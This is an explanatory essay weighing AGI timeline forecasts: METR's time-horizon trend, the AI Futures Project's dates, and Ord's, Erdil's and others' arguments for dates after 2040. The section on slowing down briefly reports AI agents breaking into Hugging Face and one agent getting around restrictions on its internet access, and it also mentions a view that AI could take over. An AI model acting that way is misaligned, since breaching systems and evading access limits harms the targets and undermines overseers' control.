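The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, turns data like these into dates. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates coding and then AI research in 2027. The method has roughly four steps:

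1. Decide how long a time horizon AI needs before it can take over coding at an AI company.
2. Extend METR's trend to that length.
3. Allow for AI speeding up its own development along the way.
4. Estimate how much longer AI needs to match the best people's "research taste", their judgement about which ideas are worth trying.

The last step produces a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that can do all of AI research. The group calls a system that could automate all white-collar work a "top-expert-dominating AI", and such a system is much closer to AGI.

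Suppose coding requires an 80 percent horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. That is 9.3 doublings from the March 2026 horizon of 3.1 hours. AI would reach it in spring 2029 if the horizon doubled every four months and in mid-2031 if it doubled every seven, so it is easy to arrive at dates around 2030. If AI also halved the four-month doubling time, the date would be late 2027. The required horizon is a guess, but the speed-up from AI affects the date more because it shortens every doubling.

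The group's dates have moved in both directions. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that at the end of 2025 Kokotajlo's own prediction was "around 2030", while the group's new model put superintelligence in 2034. After METR's study, all the group's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Eli Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. The forecasters gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 percent chance to an acceleration like the one METR reported.

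Chan and colleagues' September paper on intelligence explosions is more cautious. It cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, close to the table's dates for a month-long task.

Others changed their minds in November too. thezvi reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) covers experts who think superintelligence may arrive as early as 2027. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the default.

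Most of these revisions respond to the same study of one company, so they don't independently confirm one another. Few of the people revising their dates have seen the evidence that Anthropic withheld. The forecasters at AI Futures know the subject well, but within eleven months they moved their dates later and then three years earlier, so their medians are probably less stable than they look.

### What would rule out a date after 2040

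If METR's trend of doubling every seven months held, AI would complete a career-length task with a 50% success rate by mid-2033. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, which is 12.3 doublings above 16 hours. For AI to reach that point only in 2040, the average doubling time would have to be more than 13 months, nearly twice METR's original estimate. Anyone who puts AGI after 2040 therefore has to expect the trend to slow sharply, or think that the time horizon leaves out something AGI needs.

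The measurements can't yet rule out a slowdown, or the possibility that the horizon fails to capture what matters. Ruling out a slowdown would require the pace of progress to keep rising over several generations of models at more than one company, with evidence that outsiders could examine. So far METR has reported on one company, and the estimates from its different methods range down to almost no acceleration. Showing that the horizon captures what matters would require similar gains on messy work in many occupations, with the results judged by the people who need the work. OpenAI's in-house data and the papers that Kirgis and colleagues tested currently suggest that AI is not making similar gains on such work.

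The evidence against a late date is much stronger for automating AI research than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2023, researchers expected that AI would not be able to write a high-quality machine-learning paper on its own until about 2042. Agents already do the engineering for such papers, and an AI company seems to be progressing substantially faster because of them. AI would have to stop improving quite soon for that forecast to be right. HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, could still come after 2040 because it includes physical work, which none of these measurements cover.

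## The case made today for dates after 2040

In an essay, the policy researcher Helen Toner writes that many committed sceptics now say AGI is ten to twenty years away, which counted as a "short" timeline before ChatGPT. Ord discusses her essay in *Broad Timelines*.

Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, so he gives dates after 2040 a little less than even odds. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, which would be around 2035. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, said in 2025 that he expected AI to take over all remote work by about 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts have a conditional median of 2050.

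### When spending stops multiplying

Developers have been increasing the computing power used in the largest training runs about 3.6-fold a year, largely by spending more. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord points out that part of this growth came from diverting existing chip production to AI. Once AI takes most of the chips, further growth has to wait for new factories.

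Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the lead time for the next expansion. OpenAI's stock of computing, worth more than $15 billion at the time, was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. The estimate covers all of a company's computing, so the amount used for a single training run could grow faster for a while by taking a larger share of the total.

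Data is also running short, because a year of new books and scientific papers adds little to everything people have already written. Developers have responded by doing more training on problems with checkable answers, but a model may write thousands of words to learn only whether its final answer was right. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a reader asked Ord whether the boost from scaling would halve again with each generation of models. Ord replied that the slowdown is harder to describe, because each kind of scaling behaves differently.

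A simple calculation shows how such a slowdown affects the date. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute has a 10 percent chance (an invented figure) of producing AGI if earlier increases haven't. Effective compute grows about tenfold a year at Epoch AI's recent rates, so the yearly chance is 10 percent until the end of 2030. If spending then stops growing, computing increases only as chips get cheaper, by about 1.3-fold a year at the price trend Cotra assumed.

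| Yearly growth after 2030 | Years per tenfold increase | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing 3.6-fold, algorithms 3-fold (no slowdown) | 1 | 2027 | 2033 | 2048 |
| Computing 1.3-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 1.7 | 2027 | 2035 | 2061 |
| Computing 1.3-fold, algorithms 1.3-fold | 4.4 | 2027 | 2042 | 2109 |

In the last row, the yearly chance drops from 10 percent to about 2.4 percent after 2030. The next few years are therefore the most likely, but the median is 2042 and a long tail runs into the next century. Ord's forecast has the same shape, with an 80 percent interval from three to 100 years away. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast also had this shape, with a most likely year of 2028, a median of 2030, and a 10 percent chance of a date more than about 25 years away.

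A slowdown in computing alone moves the median by only two years. The median passes 2040 only if progress in algorithms slows as well. One reason to expect this, from Erdil, is that researchers seem to need a lot of computing to discover the most important improvements, which often work only at large scale. METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence against this, because the acceleration there didn't come from faster growth in training compute. But METR looked only 12 months ahead for bottlenecks, while Ord's argument is mainly about the 2030s.

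### Erdil's case from revenue

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) uses revenue to measure progress because no benchmark measures whether AI can do a whole remote job. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. Erdil scales this up to the world, allowing for countries with fewer such jobs, and gets roughly $20 trillion. He takes this as the revenue AI would earn by doing all remote work, and extrapolates from the sales of the chip company Nvidia.

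If Nvidia's sales kept growing exponentially, they would reach $20 trillion by about 2033. Erdil thought this unlikely, because industries that grow this fast usually slow down. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. He thought it more likely that AI's growth rate would fall by about 30 percent with each doubling, which puts full automation decades away. He gave full automation a 30 percent chance of happening within ten years.

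The slowdown hasn't shown up in Nvidia's sales so far. Erdil described their growth since early 2023 as linear, with annualised revenue rising by about $20 billion every quarter, or $80 billion a year. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion, 106 percent more than a year earlier, which is an annualised rise of almost $200 billion. If revenue kept growing by 106 percent a year, it would reach $20 trillion around 2032. If growth starts to slow now in the way Erdil expected, revenue would reach that level in the first half of the 2040s.

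He could therefore still be right, but his case depends on a change that has not yet begun. Nvidia's revenue is also an imperfect guide, because it measures what companies will pay for chips in the hope that AI does valuable work. If they are wrong, sales could collapse without any change in what AI can do.

Erdil's second estimate starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers do well at tasks people find hard, such as arithmetic, and badly at tasks people do effortlessly. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at tasks like researching a report online. Erdil expects AI to need at least as much computing as a human brain for the hardest remaining work. He calculates that in twenty years the world could afford chips that together perform 10²⁶ operations per second, about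 ten times the capacity of all human brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together performed about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second.

This is a better estimate of when AI could replace remote workers everywhere than of when AGI will exist. A system that could do any remote job would meet most definitions of AGI even if the world had enough chips for only a million copies. The twenty-year figure also assumes that AI computing will grow more slowly than it does now. If the world's AI computing grew 2.2-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, it would match the computing power of all human brains combined by about 2035.

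Erdil also expected that algorithmic progress would not speed up substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right about the doubling at Anthropic, that claim no longer holds. But a doubling at one company doesn't refute his separate forecast, which gave only a 10 percent chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster within a decade while the supply of computing barely grew.

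### Abilities that more computing may not supply

In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question didn't specify a date, though people often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far off. Someone could believe that the field needs a new idea and still expect a researcher to have it in three years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed". *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes him alongside other researchers who have made similar remarks.

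The transformer is about nine years old. If AGI needs one more advance of that size and that takes another nine years, AGI would arrive in 2035, or in 2044 if it needs two such advances, one after the other. The AAAI result supports a date after 2040 only when combined with a guess about how many advances remain and how long each will take. The meaning of "current approach" also keeps changing, so it may be hard to tell later whether the 76 percent were right.

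Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has offered a mathematical reason to doubt language models. A model writes its answer one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course for good, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

Under LeCun's formula, a model that makes an error on one token in a thousand gets a 1,000-token answer right 37 percent of the time and a 10,000-token answer right almost never. But AI systems now use around 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person a day. To succeed on half of these tasks, they would need an error rate of about one token in 700,000. More plausibly, they make many mistakes and then notice and fix them, which the formula rules out.

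LeCun also said in 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots were soon able to answer questions about such situations. His broader claim is that machines must learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, before they can plan as people and animals do. The French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

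*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* also argues that AI can't learn from video in anything like the way language models learn from text, despite years of research and plenty of footage. The 2026 results in software and mathematics don't settle this, because those fields require little vision. The limitation matters most for definitions of AGI that include physical work.

Karpathy's reasons are more practical. He said that AI agents don't retain what people teach them on the job, aren't good enough at using a computer and aren't reliable. He once led the self-driving software team at Tesla, where each step in reliability, from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent, took about as much work as the one before.

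Reliability lags, but it seems to be improving. The early version of Mythos completes tasks of about four minutes with 99 percent success. If that length grows as fast as METR's other horizons, it will reach a full working day between 2028 and 2030. The four-minute figure is a rough extrapolation, so this is weak evidence against Karpathy's estimate of a decade, but it is a problem for the view that unreliability alone will delay AGI past 2040.

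Ord's version of the argument has held up best. AI's recent leaps in mathematics and programming came from letting a model try a problem many times, checking each answer and reinforcing what worked. Most work can't be checked this way. For example, an AI using this method would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student days. In September 2026, years earlier than the panel expected, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier. Ord's argument would lead us to expect fast progress on these problems, because a computer can check the answers.

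He also notes that calculators, and later algebra software, took over much of mathematicians' routine work without making mathematicians obsolete. Choosing which questions matter, or inventing a field as Claude Shannon did with information theory, may be another layer of work that AI has yet to reach. The rejected results in Kirgis and colleagues' two case studies fit this view.

The best reply is that developers don't need a perfect way to check a model's work. They can pay professionals to judge it, build simulations, or have AI search for better training methods. Nobody has shown how much these substitutes can achieve. Ord accepts that AI may soon acquire the missing skills, and he doesn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

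### Later dates from stricter definitions

Some people who expect AGI after 2040 agree with the optimists about what AI will be able to do in 2035 but require more before they call it AGI. Requiring physical work delays their dates the most, since robotics lags behind software. 80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's definition too strict because it includes physical work, but also too loose because it requires neither long independent projects nor new scientific insights. A system could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

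Under the Forecasting Research Institute panel's definition, AGI need not do physical work but can cost at most five times as much as human labour. Suppose an AI system first matches professionals at fifty times the human cost. If chip prices halve every two and a half years and nothing else improves, the system would take another eight years to qualify. If algorithms also make AI three times as efficient each year, it would take less than two. The cost limit therefore explains a date after 2040 only if software improves slowly.

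The panel requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation, which could cause a longer delay. Ord compares a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who might be the best candidate for any entry-level post but couldn't yet run Apple. Senior people know their organisation's culture, have built up trust and have lived through crises that happen once a decade. He estimates that AI would need between six months and twenty years to gain this experience, depending on the job. A superintelligence built in 2033 might therefore not master the slowest occupation until 2053.

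Many copies of an AI could shorten the delay for common situations by pooling what they learn, but they could not learn from events that haven't happened yet. However, if the world already has a system more intelligent than any person, the panel's vote on whether it qualifies as AGI would matter little in practice.

The definition explains only part of the panel's caution. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. If METR's 3.1-hour result from that spring keeps doubling every four to seven months, AI will reach eight hours between September 2026 and January 2027. The experts would then be about three years too late on a near-term milestone, and their AGI dates may be too late as well. The experts also disagreed widely in 2025 about whether AI would, by 2040, at least substantially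 help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. A quarter of them put the chance above 81 percent, and another quarter put it below 30 percent.

### Slowing down by choice or by accident

Most AGI forecasts describe what developers could build if nobody stops them. Ord considers this a common forecasting mistake, because people often don't do everything they could by a given date.

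Pauses in AI training have so far been brief. In August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its newest models. In September it paused training of its most capable models again because an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

A pause that changes nothing else delays AGI by about as long as it lasts, or by less if researchers keep working and chips accumulate in the meantime. To delay AGI from a forecast date of mid-2032 to the end of 2040, governments would have to hold progress to about 40 percent of its present pace for fourteen years. A few companies couldn't do that unless their rivals also slowed down.

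Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence until society finds a strong reason to lift it. He thinks the United States and China could eventually agree to one and verify each other's compliance. During the Cold War, the superpowers sawed nuclear bombers in half and left the pieces where spy planes could photograph them, and he suggests that countries could similarly destroy matching numbers of AI chips. He also points out that scientists have mostly chosen not to clone people, even though nobody monitors every laboratory.

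The comparison with cloning is rather hopeful, since there was never much money in cloning, while companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. Ord acknowledges that a moratorium could backfire if many developers gathered just below the limit, ready to race once it ended. Still, mass unemployment could make a slowdown popular with voters, which it isn't now. That would be more likely if AI took until the mid-2030s to become transformative, so a moderate technical delay could lead to a longer political one.

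War or a collapse in investment could have a similar effect. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut the West off from its largest source of advanced chips, and investment could collapse if AI companies fail to earn back what they spend. In the calculation above, if growth in computing and progress in algorithms both slowed at the start of 2027 instead of 2031, the median would move from 2042 to about 2055. For a collapse in investment to cause that much delay, it would have to hold back research as well as spending. After the internet bubble burst in 2000, engineers kept improving the technology even though investors had lost fortunes.

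### Who has changed their dates

In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each estimated when AI would be able to do 99 percent of the jobs that were then fully remote. Their medians in *AI Timelines* were 4, 13 and 40 years away, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063. By spring 2026, Kokotajlo had moved to 2030 and Erdil's published date was 2045. The gap between the two had shrunk from 36 years to about 15, though they were no longer using quite the same definition.

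Metaculus's median date for AGI also moved later for a while. 80,000 Hours reports that it rose by two years in the year to February 2026, to 2033. Both moves came before METR's study of Anthropic, which led Kokotajlo and his colleagues to move their dates earlier again.

Some sceptics discount early dates because AI company leaders have a financial interest in them. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* makes this argument and prefers surveys of experts, citing one that put the automation of all jobs at 2116. Company leaders do have this incentive, and some give early dates. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. But some respondents seem to have misread the question that produced the 2116 date, and respondents to the same survey gave a much earlier date for machines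 that can do every task.
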